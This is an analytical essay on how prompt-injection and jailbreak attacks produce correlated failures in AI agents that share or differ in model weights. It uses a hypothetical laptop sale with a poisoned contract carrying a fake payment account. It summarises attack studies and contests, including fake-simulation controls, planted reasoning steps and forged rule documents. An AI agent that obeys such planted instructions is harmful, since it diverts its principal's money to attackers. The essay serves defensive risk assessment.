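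The effect can be large even when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical examples, the average program failed on about two inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Five programs voting together would have brought the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but seventeen were needed because some inputs were harder than others. A low failure rate is therefore no evidence of independence. A year later, Knight and Leveson's experiment found that real, separately written programs also failed together more often than independence would predict.

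In Eckhardt and Lee's analysis, the randomness comes from not knowing which programs the teams will write. In the laptop sale, it comes from the random draws made by two copies of a language model with fixed, identical weights. The same algebra applies because in both cases the two failures are independent once the input is known. Two copies of an ordinary program, which makes no random draws, would fail on the same inputs every time, like the agents in the bottom row of the table.

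*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs that teams build by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficult inputs, so the covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. In the laptop sale, suppose the two agents ran different models and 50 texts worked 90 percent of the time against A, while a different 50 worked 90 percent of the time against B. Each agent would still fall 4.5 percent of the time, but no text could compromise both, so joint failure would be less likely than if the agents failed independently. Although this is possible in theory, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application and concluded that engineers have to measure the dependence between two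 versions.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

An attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose each attempt has a 4.5 percent chance of success, regardless of earlier results. One copy then resists ten attempts 63 percent of the time (0.955¹⁰), so the attacker compromises it 37 percent of the time. If each copy faces ten attempts, the attacker compromises both at some point about 14 percent of the time (0.37²).

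That 14 percent includes cases where the third attempt compromises A and the eighth compromises B. Separate failures may be enough for the attacker if a compromised agent stays compromised. If the same attempt has to compromise both, the chance is only 2 percent.

With the uneven collection of 50 strong texts and 950 useless ones, an attacker who draws a fresh text for every attempt still compromises a given copy 37 percent of the time, but it compromises both copies 34 percent of the time, almost always with the same text. Retries help far less if the attacker keeps using one randomly chosen text, because 95 percent of the texts never work.

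Real retries are not fully independent. In the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, ten attempts produced at least one success 33.6 percent of the time, and 100 attempts did so 63 percent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 would have been about 38 and 99 percent. Some test cases were evidently much harder to break than others. A simple model that fits the results well assumes that each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance in 63 percent of cases and no chance in the rest. It gives 4.7 percent for one attempt, 34 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100.

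If both agents faced the same random case in this model, they would fail together about 0.35 percent of the time, compared with 0.22 percent if their failures were independent. The 0.35 percent figure accounts only for differences between cases. If each attempt used a new text, even huge differences in strength between texts would average out and not show up in the retry figures. Those figures are therefore compatible with a joint failure rate anywhere from roughly 0.35 to 4.7 percent.

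A simple test estimates E[pA pB] more directly. For each of many attacks, the tester gives the same text to two fresh copies of the model, one acting for the buyer and one for the seller, and records whether both fail. The fraction of attacks on which both fail estimates E[pA pB] without requiring an estimate of p(x) for any single text. Average success rates can't provide this estimate, however large the test that produced them.

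### An attacker does not choose at random

All of these averages apply to an attack drawn at random from the collection. An attacker with the uneven collection can instead try its texts one at a time on a copy of the model, and will find one that works after about 22 attempts on average. That text must be one of the strong 50. If the attacker then sends it to both agents in the laptop sale, the chance that both fail is 81 percent, compared with 4.05 percent for a random text.

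Searching the even collection would be a waste of time, because a text that has just worked is no better than the other 999, and its chance of compromising both agents is still 0.2 percent. The variance that makes two copies fail together also makes it worthwhile to look for a good attack.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the covariance formula to two systems that watch a network for intruders, where joint failure means that both miss the same attack. They note that attackers control the mix of attacks. Once somebody finds a security hole, intruders may use it intensively until it is fixed. The chance of joint failure, averaged over past attacks, can therefore be badly wrong after the discovery even if it was accurate before.

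In recent tests, a better attacker had a much higher average success rate against the same model in the same scenarios. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' safety tests, describes two automated attackers that Gray Swan trained to plant instructions in coding tasks. Each had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on and no additional safeguards, the older attacker succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts. The newer one, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 19.47 percent.

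If two copies of Sonnet 5 faced these attackers in equivalent situations, the lowest possible chance that both would be compromised is the square of each attacker's average success rate. That is about one in 110,000 for the older attacker and one in 26 for the newer one. A 65-fold increase in the success rate against one agent therefore raises this minimum more than 4,000-fold.

The true joint rates would be higher, because the successes were uneven. If every attempt had a 0.3 percent chance of success, the older attacker should have broken about 18 of the 40 scenarios at least once, but it broke only seven. Anthropic calls the newer test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it attacked and had many attempts. A real attacker usually knows less about its target. Still, the original 0.3 percent would have been a poor basis for estimating the risk to two copies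 of the same model.

### Where the assumptions break down

The variance formula requires the two copies to be in equivalent situations, and a buyer's agent and a seller's agent rarely are. Suppose that 25 of the 50 strong texts offer a new payment account, which can deceive both agents, and the other 25 tell the agent to accept the asking price, which can only hurt a buyer. Random attacks still compromise the buyer's agent 4.5 percent of the time, but they compromise the seller's agent only 2.25 percent of the time and both agents 2.03 percent of the time. If all 50 texts told the agent to accept the asking price, the two agents could never fail together, even though they have the same weights. The covariance formula still works in these cases if the tester measures pA and pB separately.

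Different system prompts also make the two probabilities differ, but it is hard to say by how much. If the buyer's agent alone had a warning against changed bank details, and it worked as well as the one in *Mind Viruses*, pB would be close to zero for those attacks, and so would the chance of joint compromise. Less targeted differences between the prompts may have little effect. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that prompting strategy had a negligible influence on whether AI-written programs failed on the same inputs, while the choice of model was the dominant factor. That study concerned programming errors, not attacks, so it is only weak evidence about what would happen in a sale.

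p(x) depends on the whole agent, including its tools and permissions, and not just on the model. A buyer's agent that needs its principal's approval for every new payee can be completely fooled by the poisoned contract and still not pay. The type of task can also change the rate. The older attackers succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 0.3 percent of attempts in coding tasks, but in 2.25 percent when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Gray Swan optimized the attacks for each setting, so the difference isn't due to the tools alone. Still, it would be unwise to apply a rate measured on a seller's agent that only reads messages to a buyer's agent that browses the web.

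As a remedy, Littlewood and Strigini suggest doing the calculation separately for each type of attack and each set of conditions, then weighting the results by how often each combination occurs. In the laptop example, a tester would separate attacks on the payment account from attacks on the price. If the success rate against at least one of the agents is nearly constant within a type, multiplying the two agents' average success rates is accurate for that type. The tester still has to guess the weights, because they depend on what attackers will do.

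A harder problem is that the agents talk to each other. The product pA(x) × pB(x) is correct only if A's failure has no effect on B, and in a negotiation A's next message goes straight into B's context. The calculation then has to follow the order of events:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A has failed and written to B)

Suppose a planted message reaches only the seller's agent and succeeds 4.5 percent of the time, and the buyer's agent pays into the account that the compromised agent gives it in 80 percent of those cases. Both agents then fail 3.6 percent of the time, 18 times as often as the 0.2 percent expected if the two agents failed independently. This result does not depend on the variance between attacks or on the shared weights.

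Littlewood and Strigini describe the same danger for servers meant to back each other up. If one compromised server can subvert the rest, the group is only as secure as its weakest server, and each additional server gives the attacker another way in. Messages can also lower the risk. A seller's agent that warned its partner, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in *Mind Viruses*, could stop a buyer's agent from paying when it otherwise would have.

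## How reliably an attack on one copy works on another

A poisoned contract that fools the seller's agent in the laptop sale will also fool the buyer's agent if the two share the relevant weakness, so the risk depends on how closely their weaknesses match. In a study published in October 2026, Chang and colleagues measured this match in models that are near-copies. They built 150 small language models with known family relationships and recorded which jailbreaks worked on each.

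### Models from the same pretraining run

Companies train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model starts from random weights and learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues took three pretrained models for each of 25 text collections, which they call data recipes. The three differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights and the order of their data. The researchers then post-trained each of these 75 models twice on the same examples, changing only the order. Every model had one billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.

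Each of the resulting 150 models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. A prompt's success rate on a model was the share of the 20 answers that were not refusals.

If two models have the same weak points, the prompts with high success rates on one will also have high success rates on the other, and the two sets of rates will correlate. But a rate based on 20 answers is noisy, and the noise would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly. The researchers therefore checked how well each model agreed with itself, by comparing its odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. This gave them a reliability, ρ, for the full set of 20 answers, which they used to correct the correlation between any two models a and b:

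corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(ρa × ρb)

For example, if two models' rates correlated at 0.93 and both had a reliability of 0.95, the corrected correlation would be 0.98. The study's averages were:

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | A reliable prompt is reliable on the other model too | The best template is best on the other model too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
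| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in one model's success rates that the other's account for. This share is about 97 percent for models from the same pretraining run, 66 percent for models from separate runs on the same data, and 61 percent for models from separate runs on different data. Most of the drop therefore comes from the new run, and changing the data as well lowers the share by only 5 more points.

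The carry-over figure is only 75 percent despite a correlation of 0.984, in large part because of the cutoff. Chang and colleagues count a prompt as reliable if it works at least nine times in ten. A prompt that works 90 percent of the time will reach 18 successes out of 20 in only about 68 percent of tests, so it would often miss the cutoff even on a perfect copy. They also took the tenth of the prompts that worked best on one model and measured how often those worked on another, which avoids this problem. The prompts were 99.4 percent as successful on a model from the same run, 93.1 percent on one from a new run with the same data, and 91.9 percent on one with different data. So in these small models, the strongest prompts worked nearly as well on other models, and a shared run added only a little.

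A shared run matters more for which attack works best. Some of the prompts use one of 91 templates, reusable pieces of text that can wrap many different harmful requests. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on its near-copy in 67 percent of pairs, but on a model from another run in only 27 percent. The ranking of templates differed between near-copies mostly when the templates performed about equally well. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, the order was reversed on a near-copy 2.2 percent of the time and on a model from another run 25.3 percent of the time.

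The pattern of weak points is specific enough to identify a model's pretraining run. Chang and colleagues picked the right run from 75 candidates 98 percent of the time, using success rates on just 50 randomly chosen prompts.

They also repeated one pretraining run twice, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Small differences in how the hardware did its arithmetic made the runs diverge. The resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with the original and with each other, not much higher than the correlation between models from unrelated runs on the same data. Someone who wanted to reproduce all of a model's weaknesses would therefore need its weights, because following the company's training recipe exactly would not be enough.

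These results look solid for models of this kind. The ranking of the three relationships was the same for all 25 data recipes, and near-copies also correlated at about 0.98 or higher at 150 million and 300 million parameters. The study's weakest part is its automatic judge, which missed many refusals and put the average success rate at 53 percent. An audit lowered that to 28 percent. But when two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers by hand, the near-copies still agreed with each other more than models from different runs did.

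### Why identical weights can give different outcomes

Two deployed copies are more alike than any pair in the study, because they also share their post-training. Given the same context and settings, they calculate the same probability for every token, apart from tiny rounding differences between servers. Each attack therefore has the same chance of success on both. This is true of flagship models as well as small ones, because it follows from the copies having identical weights.

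How often both copies fail together depends on how the success rates of attacks vary, and the small models are a much less certain guide to that variation on a flagship model. Even after the audit's correction, the small models failed to refuse more than a quarter of the time, whereas attacks on the best models of late 2026 rarely succeed at the first attempt. Flagship models also go through far more safety training, and an agent that reads planted instructions while using tools is in a different situation from a chat model answering a single prompt. Larger versions of the study would take a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models of seven billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 hours on an A100 data-center processor.

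The study's near-copies may still be relevant to real sales. A buyer may move its agent to a new release while the seller's agent stays on the old one. If the vendor built both releases from one pretraining run, they are related in much the same way as the near-copies. However, vendors usually change what a model learns in post-training, not just the order of the examples, so real releases probably have less in common than the near-copies do.

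True copies in the same context differ only in the random sampling of tokens, but a small early difference can grow because each token influences the ones that follow. Suppose both agents in the laptop sale read the hidden passage about the clearing account and reason about it before acting. In 70 percent of cases, an agent starts its reasoning by assuming the account is part of the contract, and then accepts it 90 percent of the time. In the other 30 percent, the agent starts by remarking that the instruction is odd, and then accepts the account only 10 percent of the time.

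Overall, the attack works 66 percent of the time against each agent. If the draws are independent, it works on both agents in 44 percent of sales and on exactly one in 45 percent. In that 45 percent, the two agents reach opposite conclusions even though they have the same weights and read the same text.

Random draws do not affect every prompt this much. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Larsen in which different draws and temperatures changed a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts, on average. If attacks on agents follow a similar pattern, most texts will either work on both copies or fail on both, but a substantial minority may work on one and fail on the other.

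### Running successful attacks again

The best evidence on commercial models comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest in which people tried to hijack agents through the material they read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the contest, including against the same model and in the same scenario where each had originally worked. Many of these same-model repeats failed. On the Claude and GPT models, at least 50 percent worked again, about the same as on more vulnerable models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

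Contestants succeeded in only 0.5 percent of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, but a text that had worked once on that model worked on a fresh copy 50 percent of the time, roughly a hundred times the average rate. If a buyer's and a seller's agent both ran Opus 4.5 in equivalent situations, a typical contest attempt would compromise both about once in 400 tries, compared with once in 40,000 if their failures were independent.

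These estimates are rough. Only 44 of the rerun attacks had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5, so sampling error alone could shift its repeat rate by about 15 percentage points in either direction. Dziemian and colleagues also selected no more than nine successful attacks per model and scenario, so the sample doesn't reflect how often each kind of attack succeeded in the contest.

Attacks that succeed by luck lower the repeat rate. A contestant who tries 100 texts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, has a 63 percent chance of at least one win, but the winning text still has only a 1 percent chance of working again. If all the successes had been like this, hardly any would have worked a second time. A repeat rate of half or more means that many of the texts had a high chance of working on each try.

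The contest's scoring also lowers the repeat rate. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply met further criteria, chiefly that it gave no hint of what had happened. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply passed about 24 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If an agent made the payment in a rerun but mentioned it, the attack would therefore count as a failure. The laptop buyer would still lose $600, although an honest report might come in time to stop the payment. For theft, the repeat rate that matters could therefore be higher than the one the contest measured.

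Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the contest and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5 percent, yet successful attacks were about equally repeatable on both. A more robust model makes joint compromise rarer because fewer texts work on it, but its copies still share vulnerabilities, so a text that works on one copy has a good chance of working on another.

### How often attacks succeed in late 2026

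The contest tested models from 2025, and the best current models resist attacks better. Google tested its Gemini 4 models on a set of planted instructions from Gray Swan. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), 0.7 percent of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon and none succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon.

OpenAI reports separate figures for direct attacks, in which a user's message tries to override higher-priority instructions, and indirect attacks, which reach the model through a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026, about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's October figures, the newer GPT-6 Sol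 resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of indirect ones, so 0.01 percent and 2.87 percent succeeded.

The poisoned contract would be an indirect attack, because the agent opens it with a tool. A message from the counterpart could be a direct or an indirect attack, depending on whether the software presents it to the model as a user's message or as the result of a tool call. Two firms could both run GPT-6 Sol but present the other side's messages to it differently. The gap between 0.01 and 2.87 percent doesn't show how much this difference matters, because the direct and indirect tests used different attacks.

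Gray Swan also publishes results from its own tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. In the prompt-injection test, Gemini 4 Argon failed within 15 attacks 2.3 percent of the time and Carbon 2.5 percent, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model, did worst, failing 94.3 percent of the time. If a buyer and a seller both used Nemotron, an attacker with 15 attempts at each could expect to compromise both, even if their failures were uncorrelated.

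| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Success after repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0% | 2.5% within 15 | Help Net Security; iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.7% | 2.3% within 15 | Help Net Security; iAfrica |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect attacks | 2.87% | – | Cross |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks | 3.77% | – | TechRepublic |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | 94.3% within 15 | iAfrica |

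Readers can't use the table to rank models from different developers, because Google, OpenAI and Gray Swan used different attacks and scenarios. Even the two figures for each Gemini model come from different tests. Carbon's zero means that one set of attacks failed, but some attacks in Gray Swan's tracker succeeded against the same model.

When a vendor replaces a model that both sides use, both agents get the new version's weaknesses at the same time, and new versions don't always improve on old ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted how both models handle high-risk requests after noticing that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's latest system card, thezvi notes that some safeguard results slipped for Claude Fable 5.2, though most remained very high.

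### A buyer's copy and a seller's copy

The contest reruns tested each attack in the same conversation it was written for. Contestants could read that conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger. In the laptop sale, the buyer's agent has a different conversation in front of it than the seller's agent does. A 50 percent repeat rate is therefore probably too high an estimate for a text that has fooled the seller's agent, unless the text suits both roles.

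An attack on an agent usually combines a way to get the model to obey with instructions for what to do. The first part can be highly reusable. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that, with small changes in wording, worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios. In all of them, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and offered it fake controls. The scenarios ranged from shopping to software development, so the same method could probably work on both a buyer's and a seller's agent.

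How well a jailbreak template works also depends on the harmful request it is paired with. Chang and colleagues isolated this effect by estimating each template's general strength and each request's general difficulty, then removing both from the success rates. After this adjustment, the correlation between near-copies exceeded that between models from different runs by 0.525, up from 0.210. A model's weak points therefore include specific combinations of template and request. If an attacker keeps the template but changes the request to suit the other agent's role, success on the first copy is a weaker predictor of success on the second.

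No comparable experiment has tested the same texts on buyer and seller copies of a current flagship model. The closest is the *Agent Smith* simulation, which used a much weaker model and an image designed for both roles. It shows that an attacker can design one attack to work in both roles, but it did not measure how often a text written for one role also works in the other.

#### Tools and safeguards

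The tools an agent uses can matter as much as its weights. VentureBeat describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in which attackers never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning, a single attempt worked 17.8 percent of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded 78.6 percent of the time, or 57.1 percent with additional safeguards.

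These figures don't isolate the effect of the tools, because the tasks differed as well, and the contest's figures have the same limitation. In the contest, attacks succeeded in 4.82 percent of attempts against agents that called tools through text, 3.13 percent against agents that operated a graphical interface and 2.51 percent against coding agents. Only one strategy ranked among the three most successful in more than one setting. An attacker who wants one text to work on both a message-reading agent and a web-browsing agent may therefore have to use a strategy that isn't the best one for either.

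Two agents can also run the same model behind different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), but Fable has stricter filters for cybersecurity and biology. The filters would probably not affect an attack that uses a fake payment account. But if a planted instruction looked like a hacking task, Fable's filter could block the request, and Anthropic would route it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A seller's agent on Mythos might process the same instruction with the shared model, so the two agents would be running different models for that step.

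#### System prompts and reasoning

A system prompt that addresses the attack directly, like the warning in *Mind Viruses*, can protect one copy while the other, without that prompt, remains exposed. But Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* states that system prompts alone can't solve prompt injection, and Gemini also uses separate classifiers and fixed rules.

Many models can write out their reasoning before they act, and two copies may differ in whether this is switched on. In the contest reruns, 30 percent of attacks worked on the version of Kimi K2 that reasons first and 35 percent on the version that doesn't. The difference is small, and reasoning may not explain all of it, because Moonshot, which makes Kimi K2, trained the two versions separately.

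Whether a model reasons before answering could also change which attacks work on it. The contest's most successful strategy was to plant fake reasoning steps for the agent to continue, but most of the models had reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues don't know whether the strategy would work as well with reasoning switched on. If the buyer's copy reasons before paying and the seller's copy answers immediately, this type of attack could easily work on only one of them.

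#### Long tasks

A buyer's agent may have spent an hour comparing laptops before it opens the contract, while the seller's agent has read only a few messages. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models on long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. It reports successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which had resisted every attack in Google's test. PromptArmor calls it the only benchmark known to have broken Carbon's defenses, although Gray Swan's tracker also records failures by the model.

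The successes may be due to stronger attacks rather than longer tasks, because PromptArmor bases its attacks on real ones its researchers discovered. A tester would have to plant the same text early and late in an otherwise identical task to separate the two effects. Until someone does, a short test of the seller's agent is weak evidence about a buyer's agent that has been working for an hour, even if both run Carbon.

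## How far attacks transfer between different models

Suppose the laptop's seller has an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the buyer has one built on Claude Opus 4.5. The two agents have different weights, so a contract that fools one may have no effect on the other. Researchers say an attack transfers when it works on one model and also works on a different one. Published transfer rates range from zero to about 90 percent, depending heavily on how hard the first model was to fool and which attacks the researchers counted.

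### From altered images to planted text

Researchers first noticed transfer in image recognition. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks that the researchers had trained separately. An attacker could therefore create such a picture using their own network, then use it against one they couldn't inspect.

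Zou and colleagues applied transfer attacks to language models in 2023, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method, GCG, adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps single tokens for ones that make the model more likely to start its answer by agreeing. The finished string looks like gibberish. The method needs the model's weights, so they built their strings on open models, and found that some of them also worked on commercial chatbots.

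A year later, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade and colleagues reported that such strings often failed on other models, especially those trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. Also in 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that they had failed to find images that would jailbreak one vision-language model and also work on another.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested how well GCG strings transfer between agents. Their agents worked with simulated email, banking, travel and team-chat tools, and the researchers planted instructions in the material the agents read. They wrapped each instruction in 30 tokens chosen by GCG, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They then took strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and ran them unchanged on seven other models:

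| Model | Strings built for one task | Strings built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original target) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% each | Under 2% each |

This mostly settles the disagreement between the 2023 and 2024 papers for strings built on a single small model, which transfer within a model family and largely fail outside it. GCG may also be a weak method for attacking agents in general. In a side experiment, Hofer and colleagues found that picking replacement tokens at random worked about as well as using the model's weights to choose them.

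Attacks written in readable language succeed more often than GCG strings. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write injections and improve them by trial and error, and 45 percent succeeded on Qwen3-4B, about twice the rate for the strings. The same procedure reached nearly 5 percent on GPT-5 itself, where the strings almost never worked. The GPT-5 result isn't transfer, because the researchers optimized those injections directly against that model.

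Some readable attacks transfer better than others. Text disguised as an official override often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first try but mostly failed on GPT-5. The injections that worked on GPT-5 fit in with the user's task.

Jailbreaks also vary in how well they transfer. Another survey called *SoK*, which covers jailbreaks rather than commerce between agents, compared 13 methods by building prompts on four models and trying them on three others. On average, prompts that hid the request in a cipher worked on the new models 3.7 percent of the time, and prompts that used persuasion worked 35.8 percent of the time. The most transferable method, which pushes a model to begin its reply with agreement, reached 43.4 percent. The three target models were all open and fairly small, so the rates would probably be lower on a flagship model.

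### Attacks on strong models transfer best

The most detailed transfer test on agents comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the contest whose same-model reruns gave a repeat rate of about 50 percent for Opus 4.5. Gray Swan ran it for three weeks with help from government AI institutes and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack and Gemini 2.5 Pro the easiest. The contest hid the models' names, so participants couldn't choose a target by reputation.

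Dziemian and colleagues tried the 2,679 rerun attacks on all 13 models and on two that had not been in the contest, Gemini 3 Pro and the non-reasoning version of Kimi K2. The results depended on which model an attack had originally beaten:

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 50% (same-model rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
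| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Only 44 attacks in the sample had succeeded against Opus 4.5, but each of the other models was vulnerable to at least 44 percent of them. If one of these attacks has fooled a buyer's agent running Opus, the seller has good reason to worry, whatever model their own agent runs on. By contrast, none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen because those attacks had failed on every closed model.

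Some attacks worked on several models with hardly any changes. The fake-simulation text that worked in 21 scenarios also worked against nine models, and one participant wrote all 63 versions of it. Another participant wrote 11 similar texts, made to look like formal documents replacing the agent's rules, which worked against five models in eight scenarios. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered templates like these.

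Dziemian and colleagues warn that the contest results may overstate how well attacks transfer, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. Nobody attacked Gemini 3 Pro during the contest, but 16 percent of the 2,679 attacks worked on it, compared with 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A substantial share of attacks therefore transferred to a model that no participant had practiced on, although Google may also have made the newer model more resistant in general.

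The 44 successful attacks on Opus also come from a narrow set of situations, because participants beat it in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. If those scenarios are easy to exploit on any model, they account for some of the attacks' apparent strength. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model. They had vendors switch off their separate filters, so a commercial product could be harder to attack than the model inside it.

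*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest, in which almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 older models. The pattern was much the same. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models transferred best, and the less robust models were vulnerable to attacks from almost any other model. The paper warns that shared vulnerabilities could cause different AI systems to fail together. However, both contests let participants reuse their attacks, so the results have the same bias.

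### Why a transfer rate depends on which attacks are counted

The TRAP benchmark avoids this bias by testing every model on the same fixed set of attacks. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) built it on copies of six websites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. They paired each of 18 everyday tasks with each of 35 planted texts, making 630 pairs. Each text combined one of seven persuasion techniques, such as mentioning what other people have done, with one of five known ways to manipulate language models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link to the attacker's website.

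Injections that had worked on GPT-5 also worked on the five other models 82.5 percent of the time on average. For injections that had worked on DeepSeek-R1, the average was 39.1 percent. Much of this difference comes from how the averages are calculated rather than from the GPT-5 injections being more portable.

Of the 630 injections, 80 succeeded against GPT-5, 273 against DeepSeek-R1, and 71 against both. The transfer rate was therefore 88.8 percent from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 (71 of 80) but only 26.0 percent in the other direction (71 of 273).

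If GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 failed independently, about 35 of the 630 injections would fool both (630 × 80/630 × 273/630). The overlap would reach its maximum of 80 if every injection that fooled GPT-5 also fooled DeepSeek-R1.

| | Independent failures | Actual result | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-5's attacks that work on DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Share of DeepSeek-R1's attacks that work on GPT-5 | 13% | 26% | 29% |
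| Share of all 630 pairs in which both models fail | 5.5% | 11.3% | 12.7% |

The actual results are much closer to a strict ranking than to independence. An injection that worked on one of the two models was about twice as likely as an average injection to work on the other, in both directions. The two models' failures therefore have a large positive covariance, even though OpenAI and DeepSeek developed the models separately.

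Injections that succeed against one model can transfer to others at a high rate even if the first model was not well defended. Only 17 percent of the injections succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick, and those transferred about 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than those that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Maverick completed just 22 percent of the tasks when nobody was attacking it, so many injections may have failed because it got stuck before it could click anything.

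Some situations were also easier to exploit than others on every model. Korgul and colleagues used a button for some tasks and a link for others. Buttons accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and 77.5 percent of failures across all six models. In the laptop sale, a false account number might similarly fool two unrelated models because it appears where an agent expects to find payment details.

The contest's results show how much a single target's measured success rate can depend on which attacks are chosen. Of the 2,679 attacks, 2.5 percent, or about 67, succeeded against Opus 4.5. Roughly 22 of those successes would have come from the 44 attacks that had worked on it before. The other 2,635 attacks, which had worked only on other models in the sample, would account for about 45 successes, a rate of about 1.7 percent. For attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, the rate was zero. Judging the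 risk to a real sale from a transfer rate therefore requires knowing where the attacks came from.

### Why different models share weaknesses

Attacks may transfer between models because the models learn to process language in similar ways. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

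The study applied 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. Every model answered every prompt ten times, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it provided. The average of the ten scores was the jailbreak's strength on that model. The jailbreak counted as successful if its highest score was at least 0.5.

To measure how similar two models were, the researchers used 10,000 ordinary prompts that had nothing to do with jailbreaks. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a representation. Prompts that the model treats as similar have representations that lie close together. For each prompt, Angell and colleagues found the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest to it, using a layer about 80 percent of the way through the model. They did this separately for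 each model and compared the results:

similarity = neighbor links found in both models / neighbor links found in at least one

A similarity of 1 means two models group all the prompts the same way. The measure doesn't use the numbers themselves, so it can compare models of different sizes.

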